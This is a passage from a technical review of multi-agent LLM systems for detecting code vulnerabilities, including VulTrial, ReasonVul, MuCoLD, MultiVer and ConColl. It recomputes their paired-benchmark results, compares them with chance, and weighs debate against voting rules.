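The security researcher makes two accusations. The first, an out-of-bounds read, is correct. The second, about data types, is misleading because the function already handles unsupported types safely.

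The code author admits the out-of-bounds read and proposes a fix. It disputes the second accusation, arguing that the code already covers unsupported types. The moderator summarises both positions and notes which accusation the author accepted.

The review board rules the out-of-bounds read valid and of high severity, which is enough to flag the function. It agrees with the author that the existing code is safe with respect to data types, but because somebody might change the code later, it rules that accusation partially valid, rates it medium severity and recommends monitoring.

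The final label is right, but the trial contributed little to it, because the researcher had already named the real flaw and the defence did not contest it. The second accusation better illustrates the rule that only a fully valid, high-severity finding counts. The board upheld part of a charge against code it considered safe, because of a change nobody had made, and only this rule kept the finding from counting. A better demonstration would also have put the repaired version on trial, since most systems struggle to recognise repaired code as safe.

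### Twice as many correct pairs

Widyasari and colleagues ran VulTrial on the 435 pairs in PrimeVul's current test set, with GPT-3.5 and with GPT-4o. They compared it with the single step-by-step prompt from Ding and colleagues and with an adapted GPTLens. The accuracy column is again calculated from P-C and P-R.

| Backbone | Method | P-C | P-V | P-B | P-R | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
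| GPT-3.5 | One agent | 6.21% | 4.79% | 83.51% | 5.50% | 50.4% |
| GPT-3.5 | GPTLens | 4.60% | 89.20% | 0.69% | 5.51% | 49.5% |
| GPT-3.5 | VulTrial | 15.63% | 9.20% | 60.92% | 14.25% | 50.7% |
| GPT-4o | One agent | 9.20% | 9.89% | 74.26% | 6.67% | 51.3% |
| GPT-4o | GPTLens | 10.11% | 55.40% | 28.05% | 6.44% | 51.8% |
| GPT-4o | VulTrial | 18.62% | 41.15% | 28.74% | 11.49% | 53.6% |

The paper reports that, with GPT-4o, VulTrial beats the single agent by 102% and GPTLens by 84% on P-C, the number of pairs in which both functions are labelled correctly. VulTrial labelled 81 pairs correctly, against 40 for the single agent and 44 for GPTLens. But it also labelled both functions wrongly in 50 pairs, against 29 and 28. Overall, it labelled 466 of the 870 functions correctly, only 20 more than the single agent (446) and 15 more than GPTLens (451).

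*MetaVul* (Ceka, Garg and colleagues, 2026), which Widyasari co-wrote, reports precision, recall, false positive rate and accuracy for the same three GPT-4o runs, and its accuracies match the recomputed ones. Widyasari and colleagues took the single agent's GPT-3.5 row from Ding and colleagues, however, and its percentages fit the original 564 pairs, so the claimed 152% improvement with GPT-3.5 compares scores from two different test sets.

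A coin flip would score a P-C of 25%, about 109 pairs here, which is higher than any system in the table. But VulTrial got 81 pairs correct and 50 reversed, and a coin would produce a split that lopsided less than 1% of the time. That is a small but real achievement, since Cichoń and Dmitruk could not distinguish the VPS of 37 of their 68 single models from zero, even with a larger pool of pairs. The improvement over the single GPT-4o agent is less certain. If we treat the two runs as independent samples, the 2.3-point gap in accuracy is about 1.4 standard errors.

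A good part of the rise in P-C comes from VulTrial flagging more code. The single agent flagged only 18% of functions, which limited how many pairs it could get right. Under Cichoń and Dmitruk's formula, *p*(1 − *p*), flagging 18% of functions at random gives a P-C of 15%, and flagging 56%, as VulTrial did, gives 25%. The change in flag rate alone would thus multiply a random detector's P-C by about 1.7, and VulTrial's P-C was 2.0 times the single agent's.

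VulTrial labelled the two versions differently in 131 pairs, and the single agent did so in 69. The labels were the right way round in 62% of those pairs for VulTrial and 58% for the single agent. With GPT-3.5, VulTrial labelled the versions differently in 130 pairs and got 52% of them right.

VulTrial on GPT-4o cleared 47% of the fixed functions, compared with 77% on GPT-3.5 and 83% for the single GPT-4o agent. This suggests that VulTrial was worse at recognising safe code on GPT-4o than on GPT-3.5, although Widyasari and colleagues read the fall in P-B between the two models as an improvement in that ability.

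The comparison also depends on which single agent is used. Ceka and colleagues started with a single GPT-4o prompt that organises the reasoning around the function's sequences, branches and loops. With one call per function, it got 74 pairs right, close to VulTrial's 81, and its accuracy was 52.1%. They then had another agent rewrite the *harness*, the prompt and code around the model, using feedback from 202 other pairs. One rewritten version, still using one call per function, got 103 pairs right and reached 54.8% accuracy. They report that version because it had the best accuracy on PrimeVul itself, which slightly inflates its result, but even the weakest rewritten version they ran on GPT-4o got 79 of 430 pairs right, about the same share as VulTrial.

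### Why GPTLens flagged nearly everything

To give a yes or no on each PrimeVul function, GPTLens needed the minimum score that it had lacked on smart contracts. Widyasari and colleagues changed "smart contract" to "code" in the prompts, kept two auditors with up to three claims each, and combined the critic's three scores, each from 0 to 9, into one:

score = 0.5 × correctness + 0.25 × severity + 0.25 × profitability

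A function counts as vulnerable if its score is at least 5. GPTLens flagged both versions in 55% of pairs with GPT-4o and in 89% with GPT-3.5. Changing from ranking to thresholding removed most of the critic's benefit.

One cause is that the critic scores generously. The median final score was 6.75 with GPT-4o and 7.25 with GPT-3.5. Adding two points to every score would leave the ranking unchanged but let far more claims past a fixed threshold. The design doesn't tie a score of 5 to any particular probability that a claim is correct.

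The formula makes this worse because correctness supplies only half the score. A claim with 3 for correctness, 7 for severity and 7 for profitability scores exactly 5, which is enough for GPTLens to flag the function even though its critic rated the claim as probably wrong. In a ranking, such a claim would do no harm if a well-founded one came above it, but a patched function may have no well-founded claims.

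The number of claims also matters. With GPT-4o, the auditors produced an average of 5.76 claims per function out of a maximum of six, so they reached the limit on nearly every function, repaired or not. To clear a function, the critic has to mark down every claim. Suppose it wrongly accepts each false claim with probability *e*, independently of the others. With *n* claims, the chance of a false alarm is 1 − (1 − *e*)^*n*. GPTLens flagged 61.8% of fixed functions, which with *n* = 5.76 corresponds to an *e* of only about 15%, so a critic can reject about 85% of false claims and still flag most safe functions.

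The same calculation gives an *e* of about 17% for VulTrial, whose researcher made 4.11 claims per function with GPT-4o and which flagged 52.6% of fixed functions. On this estimate, the review board is no better at rejecting a false claim than the GPTLens critic, and VulTrial raises fewer false alarms because its researcher makes fewer claims. Widyasari and colleagues instead suggest that the additional agents effectively separate justified claims from unjustified ones. The estimate is rough, since claims about one function are not independent and the averages cover vulnerable and fixed functions together.

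Widyasari and colleagues also count 354 functions (253 vulnerable and 101 safe) where the author had refuted at least one accusation and the final label was still correct, and take this as evidence that VulTrial resolves disagreements well. Judging that also requires knowing how often the final label was wrong after a refutation. With labels right on about 54% of all functions, many disagreements must have ended in a wrong label. VulTrial cleared 206 fixed functions in total, so about half of them passed without the author refuting anything, presumably because the board rated the conceded problems too mild to meet the rule.

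### A cheaper model with four agents

Running VulTrial on the whole test set with GPT-4o cost about $32, nearly four times the $8.10 for the single agent. With GPT-3.5, an older and cheaper model, VulTrial cost $7.46 and reached a P-C of 15.63%, which is 70% higher than the single GPT-4o agent's 9.20%. Widyasari and colleagues conclude that a mock trial on a weak model can beat a stronger model working alone, for less money.

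The order reverses on accuracy. VulTrial on GPT-3.5 cost 64 cents less than the single GPT-4o agent but labelled fewer functions correctly, 441 of 870 against 446. Neither result is clearly better than guessing, which would get 435 right on average. VulTrial on GPT-3.5 had 68 correct pairs against 62 reversed ones, and random guessing would often do as well. The comparison shows mainly that a system can raise its P-C by giving the two versions different labels, even when it cannot tell which label belongs to which version.

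### Tuning one role at a time

Widyasari and colleagues next fine-tuned individual agents on examples built from the 50 shortest pairs in PrimeVul's validation set. GPT-4o played each role on these pairs with the answer in its prompt. The code author's prompt, for instance, included the true label, the CVE description and an instruction not to deny a real flaw. The team then kept the correct outputs, deleted the answers from the prompts and trained on the result, at a cost of about $17 per agent.

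| Tuned agents | P-C | P-V | P-B | P-R | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 18.62% | 41.15% | 28.74% | 11.49% | 53.6% |
| Researcher | 12.41% | 35.17% | 42.99% | 9.43% | 51.5% |
| Author | 11.95% | 8.97% | 72.18% | 6.90% | 52.5% |
| Moderator | 22.07% | 35.40% | 30.80% | 11.72% | 55.2% |
| Review board | 16.55% | 30.57% | 42.07% | 10.80% | 52.9% |
| Researcher and author | 7.82% | 9.20% | 76.09% | 6.90% | 50.5% |
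| Researcher, author and moderator | 7.36% | 8.51% | 77.70% | 6.44% | 50.5% |
| All four | 10.34% | 10.57% | 70.11% | 8.97% | 50.7% |

Most of the tuning did harm, probably because Widyasari and colleagues made the training examples with agents that already knew the correct answer. A researcher that knows the answer lists little else, and the examples contained only 1.25 vulnerabilities per function. After tuning, the researcher proposed 2.58 per function instead of 4.11. The author changed even more. Before tuning it conceded two accusations for every one it refuted, and afterwards it refuted four for every one it conceded. It had learned to refute accusations as if it knew they were false, without being able to tell whether they were. VulTrial then judged both versions safe in 72% of pairs.

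Tuning the moderator raised P-C to 22.07% (96 pairs), which Widyasari and colleagues attribute to its summaries becoming about 16% shorter. When the tuned version newly cleared a safe function, its summary of the researcher's case was 21% shorter, and when it newly caught a vulnerable one, its summary of the author's case was 19% shorter. If their explanation is right, the moderator may have stopped being neutral and started to play down the side it judged wrong, which would make the summary a kind of early verdict.

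The gain is small enough to be luck, however. Accuracy rose by 1.6 points, less than one standard error, and this was the best of eight configurations that Widyasari and colleagues compared on the test pairs themselves. Choosing the winner this way tends to favour a configuration that happened to do well on those pairs. In a preliminary check, they ran VulTrial three times and found a standard deviation of 0.7, but that measures variation between runs on the same pairs, not how much the results would differ on another 435 pairs.

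*Three Heads Are Better Than One* (2026), which presents the ReasonVul system, reports 22.07% for VulTrial on PrimeVul. It describes running the released prompts without fine-tuning, but 22.07% is exactly the result with the tuned moderator. This may be a coincidence. Wang and colleagues list a P-C of 18.6% and a P-R of 11.4% for VulTrial on GPT-3.5, but these are the GPT-4o results. Their VPS of 1.38 is correct for GPT-3.5. Anyone comparing a new system with VulTrial should start from the 81 pairs. The abstract of the version accepted at ICSE 2026, a software engineering conference, indirectly confirms that number by reporting gains of 41 and 37 pairs over the two baselines instead of percentages.

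### Longer trials did worse

If the back-and-forth between the agents improved VulTrial's results, more rounds should help. Widyasari and colleagues tried one, two and three rounds with the tuned moderator.

| Rounds | Calls | P-C | P-V | P-B | P-R | Accuracy | Accusations per function | Conceded per refuted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 22.07% | 35.40% | 30.80% | 11.72% | 55.2% | 4.22 | 1.73 |
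| 2 | 7 | 20.00% | 39.77% | 28.05% | 12.18% | 53.9% | 3.55 | 2.5 |
| 3 | 10 | 18.62% | 44.60% | 25.29% | 11.49% | 53.6% | 3.43 | 3 |

P-C fell with each round. The share of pairs with both versions flagged rose from 35% to 45%, even though the researcher was making fewer accusations. In 31% of predictions, the researcher dropped an accusation after the author disputed it.

Widyasari and colleagues say that the author agent also became more willing to concede. The last two columns suggest a simpler explanation. If the agent answers each accusation once, the number it conceded hardly changed, at about 2.7 per function in the first round, 2.5 in the second and 2.6 in the third, while the number it refuted fell from about 1.5 to 0.9. Disputed accusations disappeared from the list and agreed ones stayed, so by the third round the review board mostly heard the prosecutor and defender agree. A board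 in that position will tend to convict, and this one did so for repaired functions as well. The false positive rate rose from 47% to 56%, while recall rose from 57% to 63%.

The board did keep some independence. With three rounds, it overruled the author's refutation and upheld the accusation in 100 of 868 functions, which also pushed the system towards flagging functions as vulnerable.

### Removing a role

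Finally, Widyasari and colleagues removed agents from the version with the tuned moderator, and concluded that every agent is necessary.

| Agents removed | P-C | P-V | P-B | P-R | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 22.07% | 35.40% | 30.80% | 11.72% | 55.2% |
| Moderator | 7.36% | 8.51% | 77.70% | 6.44% | 50.5% |
| Author | 14.48% | 63.68% | 11.95% | 9.89% | 52.3% |
| Moderator and author | 14.48% | 61.84% | 14.48% | 9.20% | 52.6% |
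| Moderator and review board | 2.07% | 93.56% | 1.15% | 3.22% | 49.4% |

The row for the system without a moderator matches the tuning result for "researcher, author and moderator" in all four outcomes. Two different systems are very unlikely to produce the same number of pairs in every category, so one row is probably a copying error.

The ablation row without the moderator looks like the wrong one. In it, both versions pass in 78% of pairs. That fits the tuning table better than the ablation, since P-B was between 70% and 78% every time Widyasari and colleagues tuned the code author agent. The moderator adds no new argument, and the review board receives both sides' full statements anyway, so it is hard to see why losing a summary would make the board pass nearly all the code. When the code author was also absent, the moderator made almost no difference. The ICSE abstract gives no ablation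 figures to settle this. Until somebody repeats the run, the moderator's contribution is unknown, and the claim that removing it lowers P-C by 15 points should not count as evidence.

The defence has better support. Without the author agent, VulTrial found 78% of the vulnerable functions but also flagged 74% of the fixed ones. Adding the agent lowered those figures to 57% and 47%. It removed more false alarms than real findings, so accuracy rose by about three points. Without both the author and the moderator, the remaining auditor and critic reached 52.6% accuracy in two calls. The full trial's lead of 2.6 points over this pair is again about 1.4 standard errors.

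The last row shows why the defence can't also be the jury. In that arrangement, VulTrial flagged a function whenever the author agent conceded at least one accusation, which it did for 96% of functions even though its prompt tells it to defend its work with confidence.

### One vulnerable function in a hundred

Suppose that 1 function in 100 is vulnerable, and that each system keeps the recall and false positive rate it had on PrimeVul with GPT-4o. For VulTrial these are 59.8% and 52.6%. Out of 10,000 functions:

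| System | Real flaws found (of 100) | False alarms | False alarms per real finding |
|---|---|---|---|
| One agent | 19 | 1,639 | 86 |
| GPTLens | 66 | 6,122 | 93 |
| VulTrial | 60 | 5,212 | 87 |
| VulTrial, tuned moderator | 57 | 4,666 | 81 |
| Flagging everything | 100 | 9,900 | 99 |

A reviewer reading VulTrial's reports would find about 87 false alarms for each real flaw, slightly more than with the single agent. VulTrial finds three times as many flaws, which may matter a lot to somebody who has time to read every report, but each report is no more likely to be correct. Ceka and colleagues likewise report similar precision on the balanced test, 53.6% for the single agent and 53.2% for VulTrial.

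On ordinary safe code the figure should be lower, but halving the false positive rate would still leave about 44 false alarms per finding. The rate can also be higher. On SVEN, another paired dataset, Wang and colleagues found that VulTrial with GPT-4o flagged 95% of the safe functions. A mock trial with these error rates needs an earlier step that removes most of the safe code, and *TitanCA* (2026), a pipeline that has found flaws in real software, runs VulTrial only as its third module.

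## MuCoLD and ReasonVul: agents that discuss until they agree

In a peer discussion, the agents that argue also decide, whereas VulTrial has a separate review board that acts as a jury. If the agents never agree, the system needs a fallback, such as a vote.

### A tester and a developer

Mao, Li and colleagues (2024) modelled MuCoLD, an early system of this kind, on code review in *Multi-role Consensus through LLMs Discussions for Vulnerability Detection*. Earlier prompts had mostly cast the model as a tester, and the researchers wanted a developer's view as well.

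The tester reads the code first and answers 1 (vulnerable) or 0 (not vulnerable) with a short reason. The developer receives the code and the tester's answer, then gives its own. The two question each other for up to five rounds, in replies of at most 120 tokens, and stop once they agree. If they don't, the tester's latest answer stands, because testers usually carry the main responsibility in a review. The developer can therefore change the result only by persuading the tester. In the paper's example, the tester flagged code for joining two buffers without validating them. The developer pointed out that the code properly sets the joining function's size limit, and the tester withdrew its claim.

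Both roles ran on GPT-3.5. The test used C and C++ code with flaws in four categories (library calls, arithmetic, arrays and pointers), in three mixes of 1,000 segments of which 80%, 50% or 20% were vulnerable. On average, discussion produced relative gains of 13.48% in precision, 18.25% in recall and 16.13% in F1 over a single tester, but used nearly six times as many tokens (484% more). On the balanced mix with the simpler of two prompts, recall rose from about 65% to 75% and the false positive rate fell from 51% to 44%, so accuracy rose from 57% to 66%.

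That would be a solid improvement, but the results on the other two mixes cast doubt on the figures. A detector that reads one segment at a time has no information about the others, so its false positive rate should not depend on how many of them are vulnerable. Yet the published precision and recall imply that the single tester flagged about 83% of safe segments in the mostly vulnerable mix, 51% in the balanced one and 67% in the mostly safe one. These gaps are too large to be due to chance, so either the safe code differed between mixes or some of the numbers are wrong. In the mostly vulnerable mix, MuCoLD's F1 of 81% to 88% was below the 88.9% that flagging everything would give. Wang and colleagues later retested MuCoLD as a baseline for VulAgent.

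### Three ways to reason about code

The team behind ReasonVul, the system in *Three Heads Are Better Than One*, objects that agents with different job titles may still reason in the same way. They gave each of their three agents a different kind of reasoning. Applied to the `read_entry` function from the beginning, which refuses numbers above 255 but not negative ones, the three kinds look like this:

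- *Deductive* reasoning goes from a general rule to a case: every array position must lie within the array, this function lets negative positions through, so it breaks the rule.
- *Inductive* reasoning generalises from past cases: many functions that checked only the upper limit turned out to be vulnerable, and this one also checks only the upper limit.
- *Abductive* reasoning goes from an effect back to its most likely cause: suppose an attacker has read memory that lies before the table. A negative position would explain it, and nothing here prevents one.

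To see whether these styles catch different flaws, the team ran three existing tools on PairVul, a set of vulnerable and fixed functions from the Linux kernel. They used SAVul for deduction, Vul-RAG for induction and VulnSage for abduction. All three tools caught few of the same vulnerabilities, and each found many that the others missed.

In three examples, only one tool found the flaw, and it was a different tool each time. A CD-ROM function converted a number to a smaller type before checking it against a limit, so a huge value could shrink and pass the check. Only SAVul flagged it, by applying a rule about such conversions. VulnSage considered an out-of-bounds access but judged the check sufficient. A disk function freed some memory but kept a pointer to it, and only Vul-RAG flagged this, because its database held a similar case. The last flaw was a race condition, in which two operations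 use the same data without coordinating. Only VulnSage found it, by starting from a hypothetical crash and looking for possible causes.

The small overlap is weaker evidence than it looks. Three detectors that each flagged 40% of functions at random would all flag a given function only 6.4% of the time, and each would have many "unique" finds. The three tools had accuracies of 53.9%, 52.0% and 49.0% on PrimeVul, so luck may account for much of the pattern. They also differ in prompts and reference material, not only in reasoning style.

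### How ReasonVul reaches a verdict

ReasonVul's agents receive different reference material as well as different instructions. The deductive agent gets five rules from the CERT C Coding Standard, a published set of rules for writing secure C, chosen because they best match the function. The inductive agent gets the most similar of 6,956 known vulnerable functions, along with its fix. The team removed any examples that also appear in the test sets. The abductive agent gets no outside material, only instructions to think like an attacker, propose ways the code might fail, trace each attack through the code and then criticise its own argument.

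The agents also run on different models. The team tested seven models in each role on PairVul and kept the one with the highest P-C: Phi-4 for deduction (21.9%), Llama 4 for induction (20.9%) and DeepSeek-V3 for abduction (22.1%). All three scored below the 25% expected from random guessing.

Each agent first judges the function without seeing the others' answers. If all three agree, ReasonVul accepts their verdict. Otherwise, they debate:

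1. Each agent receives the code, its own reference material and earlier answers, and the other two agents' latest answers with their reasons.
2. All three reply at the same time, so that none has the advantage of speaking first or last. Each either rebuts the opposing argument or changes its verdict.
3. If the verdicts now match, the debate ends. If not, there is one more round.
4. If the agents still disagree after two rounds, ReasonVul calls the function safe.

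Because LLMs tend to over-report flaws, the last rule lets a single disagreeing agent block an alarm. It gave a P-C 4.14 points higher than settling the leftover disagreements by majority, but the team compared the two rules on the test set, so the gain may be slightly overstated.

The paper gives no costs. Checking a function takes three model calls if the agents agree at once and six or nine if they don't. The agents disagreed on 542 of PrimeVul's 870 test functions, so the average was between 4.9 and 6.7 calls per function, compared with four for VulTrial. The debate calls are also longer, since each includes the earlier arguments.

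### Forty percent of pairs

ReasonVul labelled both functions correctly in 174 of the 435 PrimeVul pairs, a P-C of 40.0%. Its recall was 79.8% and its false positive rate 40.2%. These figures imply that it flagged both versions in 173 pairs, passed both in 86 and got both labels wrong in only 2. Its VPS is therefore 39.5 and its accuracy 69.8%, by far the best PrimeVul result so far in this comparison. If one function in 100 were vulnerable and these rates held, a reviewer would read about 50 false alarms for each real flaw ReasonVul caught, against about 81 at the rates the team measured for VulTrial.

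The team compared ReasonVul with 13 other systems. Detectors trained on labelled code had a P-C between 3.7% and 9.0%, while GPTLens had 13.6% and VulTrial 22.1%. ReasonVul's lead over VulTrial reflects differences in structure, models and reference material, and the tests with agents removed help to separate their effects. The P-R column below is calculated from P-C and accuracy.

| Agents | P-C | P-R | Accuracy |
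|---|---|---|---|
| Deductive only | 25.3% | 9.0% | 58.2% |
| Inductive only | 20.9% | 10.8% | 55.1% |
| Abductive only | 27.8% | 3.4% | 62.2% |
| Inductive and abductive | 35.0% | 6.1% | 64.5% |
| Deductive and abductive | 32.0% | 1.6% | 65.2% |
| Deductive and inductive | 24.6% | 9.7% | 57.5% |
| All three | 40.0% | 0.5% | 69.8% |

The abductive agent, with one call per function, beat VulTrial's 55.2% by seven points, so much of ReasonVul's lead over earlier systems comes from a single prompt and model. The other two agents and the debate added another 7.6 points, more than chance would easily produce. The published accuracy for the inductive and abductive pair, 64.5%, is inconsistent with its published precision and recall, which imply 67.4%.

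The 40% may still be optimistic. On PrimeVul's separate validation set, which the team used to choose the number of rounds, the best setting had a P-C of only 30.4% and an accuracy of 62.5%, and it reversed 5.4% of pairs. Systems usually do somewhat worse on new data than on the data used to tune them, but ReasonVul did seven points better on new data. The paper doesn't explain this gap, which is too large to be due to chance.

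On JITVUL, the 879 pairs that Yildiz and colleagues collected, ReasonVul could also read up to five functions that call the target and up to five that it calls. It reached a P-C of 28.7% and an accuracy of 63.5%, compared with 20.9% and 56.8% for VulTrial. The relative improvement in P-C is 37%, but the paper's summary of this experiment gives 65.91%. The accuracy is close to the validation result, so 63% is probably a safer estimate of ReasonVul's accuracy than 70%. Its F1 on JITVUL was 66.0%, slightly lower than the score from flagging every function as vulnerable.

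### Majority, union and unanimous votes

Voting is an obvious alternative to discussion that takes less compute. Suppose that detectors A and B flag a function and C passes it. The system flags the function under *union* voting, which requires one flag, and under *majority* voting, which requires two of three. It passes the function under *unanimous* voting, which requires all three.

Suppose each of the three detectors has a recall of 70% and a false positive rate of 40%, and their mistakes are independent. Union voting misses a flaw only if all three detectors miss it, so its recall is 1 − 0.3³, or 97.3%. Its false positive rate is likewise 1 − 0.6³, or 78.4%. Unanimous voting requires all three to flag the function, so its recall is 0.7³ and its false positive rate is 0.4³. Majority voting flags a function when exactly two or all three detectors do, so its recall is 3 × 0.7² × 0.3 + 0.7³.

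| Rule | Recall | False positive rate | Accuracy on pairs | False alarms per real finding (1 in 100 vulnerable) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One detector | 70.0% | 40.0% | 65.0% | 57 |
| Union | 97.3% | 78.4% | 59.5% | 80 |
| Majority | 78.4% | 35.2% | 71.6% | 44 |
| Unanimous | 34.3% | 6.4% | 64.0% | 18 |

Only majority voting improves both recall and the false positive rate here. Union voting finds nearly all the flaws but raises so many false alarms that the real flaws are hard to pick out. Unanimous voting produces the most trustworthy reports but misses two thirds of the flaws. If the three detectors always made the same mistakes, every row would be identical to the first. If each detector flagged vulnerable and safe code equally often, no voting rule could help, because recall and the false positive rate would rise and fall together.

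The number of votes required matters at least as much as the number of voters. *Diverse LLMs vs. Vulnerabilities* (2025) had ten models vote and required six to agree. In one detection test, seven of the ten models did better on their own than the group, because the group missed more flaws. In the tests on fixed code, the group did better than seven of the ten, because it raised fewer false alarms. The models that were best at finding flaws were generally bad at recognizing that fixed code was safe, and the group's results were in between. The group missed CVE-2009-0747, an input validation flaw, because fewer than six models spotted it.

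A system can also mix the rules. In *Enhancing LLM-Based Vulnerability Detection via Representation-Aware Logical Ensemble* (2026), one model reads the plain code, a second reads its syntax tree, and a third reads a graph of the order in which its statements can run. A majority vote improved on the plain-code model by about 2%. A rule that flags a function when the plain-code model flags it, or when both of the others do, improved on the plain-code model by about 5%. This rule cannot remove any of the plain-code model's false alarms, so the whole gain comes from functions that the other two flag and the plain-code model does not.

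### What the debate added to a vote

*Three Heads Are Better Than One* reports that majority voting settled only 49 of the 542 disagreements correctly (9%), while debate settled 389 (72%). The 9% figure can't be right, because there are only two possible verdicts, so reversing the majority's verdict would be correct 91% of the time, more often than debate.

The paper's other figures allow a better estimate. ReasonVul labelled 607 functions correctly, 389 of them after debate, so the agents were unanimous and right on the other 218. Working alone, the deductive, inductive and abductive agents were right on 506, 479 and 541 functions, or 1,526 correct verdicts in all. The 218 unanimous cases account for 654 of these, which leaves 872 for the 542 disagreements. In each disagreement, either one or two of the three agents are right. If two were right in *m* cases, then 2*m* + (542 − *m*) = 872,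 so *m* = 330.

Majority voting would therefore have settled 330 disagreements correctly, or 61%, giving an overall accuracy of 63.0%. Debate correctly settled 59 more and raised accuracy by 6.8 points. Accuracy on the validation set rose similarly, from 54.7% with a majority vote to 59.4% after one round of debate and 62.5% after two. Further rounds made the results worse, which the team attributes to the transcripts growing longer.

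This is better evidence for discussion than anything in MuCoLD or VulTrial, because the same agents produced both results. Part of the gain may come from the rule that unresolved cases count as safe. Debate also uses more calls than a vote, and this comparison doesn't show whether using the same number of calls another way would help as much.

### MultiVer: one flag is enough

In *MultiVer*, Rajan (2026) argues for union voting because a missed vulnerability can lead to a breach, while a false alarm only takes up a reviewer's time. MultiVer checks Python code with four agents, for security, correctness, performance and style. Each starts with fixed patterns, then looks up similar examples and, if necessary, consults Claude Opus 4.5. The style agent never needs the model. The agents don't read each other's verdicts. MultiVer flags the code if either the security or the correctness agent reports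 a problem, and the other two agents don't affect this decision.

Rajan tested MultiVer on 100 vulnerable functions and 102 fixed ones from PyVul, a dataset of flaws in Python packages. The security agent alone found 65.7% of the vulnerable functions, and the full system found 82.7%. Rajan compares the full system's result with the 81.3% recall of a fine-tuned GPT-3.5 and calls MultiVer the first system to beat fine-tuned models on recall without any training.

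But MultiVer's precision was 48.8%, and flagging all 202 functions would give 49.5%. The settings for which Rajan reports both error rates show why:

| Setting | Recall | False positive rate | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Union voting | 82.7% | 85.0% | −2.3 |
| Union voting without looked-up examples | 92.0% | 94.1% | −2.1 |
| Weighted voting | 37.7% | 35.3% | +2.4 |

Weighted voting counts each agent's verdict according to its past accuracy and its confidence. Switching to it from union lowered recall by 45 points and the false positive rate by about 50 points. With about 100 functions of each kind, none of the three differences is distinguishable from zero. Rajan recognises that the model cannot tell vulnerable functions from nearly identical repaired ones, and suggests training on such pairs. The argument about the cost of breaches doesn't justify using MultiVer, because reading all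 the code would also find every flaw and would save the $0.46 per function that MultiVer costs.

The comparison with GPT-3.5 is also uneven. Its scores come from *An Empirical Study of Vulnerabilities in Python Packages and Their Detection* (Quan, Wang and colleagues, 2025), which introduced PyVul and tested models in two ways. The fine-tuned GPT-3.5 got 81.3% recall and 63.9% precision on a test where the safe functions were unrelated to the vulnerable ones. MultiVer faced the harder test, where the safe functions were repaired versions of the vulnerable ones. When Quan and colleagues trained and tested GPT-3.5 on such pairs, a version trained on 300 examples flagged no vulnerable functions, and one trained on 1,500 flagged 99.3% of them with an accuracy of 50.0%. So a fine-tuned model had already exceeded MultiVer's recall on pairs, but like MultiVer it was useless for telling vulnerable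 functions from repaired ones.

### Persuasion and shared mistakes

When agents do read each other's answers, a confident wrong agent can talk the others out of a correct answer. ReasonVul's main example shows the opposite case, in which a lone agent was right. The function contains CVE-2021-41864, an integer overflow in the Linux kernel, in which a calculated number grows too large for its type and wraps around. The deductive agent checked a rule about freeing memory and found the code compliant. The inductive agent had no matching case. Only the abductive agent worked out that excessive input could cause an overflow. A vote would have cleared the function two to one, but the other two agents changed their verdicts after reading its argument.

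The same mechanism can spread a mistake, and ReasonVul's debates ended with the wrong label 153 times. The final verdicts also missed 25 real vulnerabilities that only the deductive agent had found and 12 that only the inductive agent had found.

Studies of debate on general questions suggest that groups often fail to adopt a correct minority's answer. *Understanding Communication Failures in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (Pitre, Hou and colleagues, 2026) tracked how groups of agents changed their answers on finance, medicine, ethics and other subjects. When most agents started out wrong, the group ended up right only about a third of the time. A correct minority won the others over in 5.8% of debates and lost in 13.5%. Agents also grew more confident when they were wrong, so a system can't safely let the most confident one decide. *Can LLM Agents Really Debate?* (2025) found, using logic problems,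 that majority pressure stops agents from correcting themselves and that weaker models are worse at judging whether an argument is good.

Telling agents to care about accuracy does not seem to be enough. *Talk Isn't Always Cheap* (2025) offered agents a payoff for each correct answer and found that they abandoned correct answers about as often as before, and in many cases more often.

ReasonVul has several protections against its agents persuading one another. They commit to a verdict before seeing any others, reply simultaneously, and stop after two rounds. MuCoLD has fewer protections, since its developer reads the tester's verdict before forming its own. MultiVer avoids persuasion altogether by keeping its agents separate.

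Keeping agents apart doesn't help if they make the same mistake independently. The agents in MultiVer all use the same model, as do those in MuCoLD. *M3MAD-Bench* (2026) examined 100 failed debates on general tasks and attributed 65 to agents reinforcing each other's false assumptions. Pitre and colleagues found that teams running on a single model communicated more smoothly than mixed teams but were worse at recovering from errors, probably because they shared blind spots.

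ReasonVul uses three different models and three sources of knowledge, but its agents still share many errors. They agreed immediately on 328 functions and were wrong on 110 of them, compared with about 62 expected from their individual error rates if their mistakes were independent. Debate can't correct these errors because it starts only when the agents disagree. ReasonVul was therefore less accurate on the functions where its agents agreed immediately (66%) than on those they debated (72%).

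Some of these errors may be wrong labels, and others may come from information all three agents lack, such as the code that calls the function. Adding more agents would not supply that information. Pitre and colleagues found that going from three agents to seven did not significantly reduce failures, and that assigning explicit roles had no detectable effect. On questions that require combining facts from several documents, letting the agents look things up cut the failure rate from 74.6% to 36.4%.

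## ConColl: a cascade that escalates only when the model is unsure

Tsai and colleagues presented ConColl, a confidence-gated cascade, in 2025 at EMNLP, a conference on language processing. ConColl can stop after one model call, while ReasonVul makes at least three for every function. Every stage of ConColl runs on GPT-3.5, so the user doesn't have to maintain both a small model and a large one.

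### Three stages and two thresholds

1. *One question.* The prompt asks whether the code is vulnerable and allows only "Yes" or "No" as an answer. ConColl looks up the probabilities of the two likeliest first tokens and subtracts the smaller from the larger. If this gap reaches a first threshold and the likeliest token is "Yes" or "No", that answer is final.
2. *The same question with examples.* ConColl searches 7,683 labelled training functions for vulnerable and safe ones that resemble the code, adds several to the prompt and asks again. It computes the gap in the same way and compares it with a second threshold.
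3. *A vote.* Three agents get the same question and the same examples. One prompt casts the model as a security analyst, one as a penetration tester (someone hired to break into systems) and one as a software security engineer. The majority decides.

ConColl is short for "confidence and collaboration", but the three agents in stage 3 never see each other's answers, so they vote rather than debate. The vote doesn't use the answers from the first two stages.

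If "Yes" and "No" share nearly all the probability, a gap of *g* means the more likely answer has probability (1 + *g*)/2, so a gap of 0.6 is an 80/20 split. The score takes no extra computation because the model already produces these probabilities. However, if the two most likely tokens were "Yes" and "yes", the gap could be small even though the model was certain.

This example uses the repaired version of `read_entry`, which checks for negative positions and is safe. All its numbers are invented, including the thresholds of 0.6 and 0.5, because Tsai and colleagues do not publish theirs.

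| Stage | Probability of "Yes" | Probability of "No" | Gap | Threshold | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.55 | 0.40 | 0.15 | 0.6 | go on |
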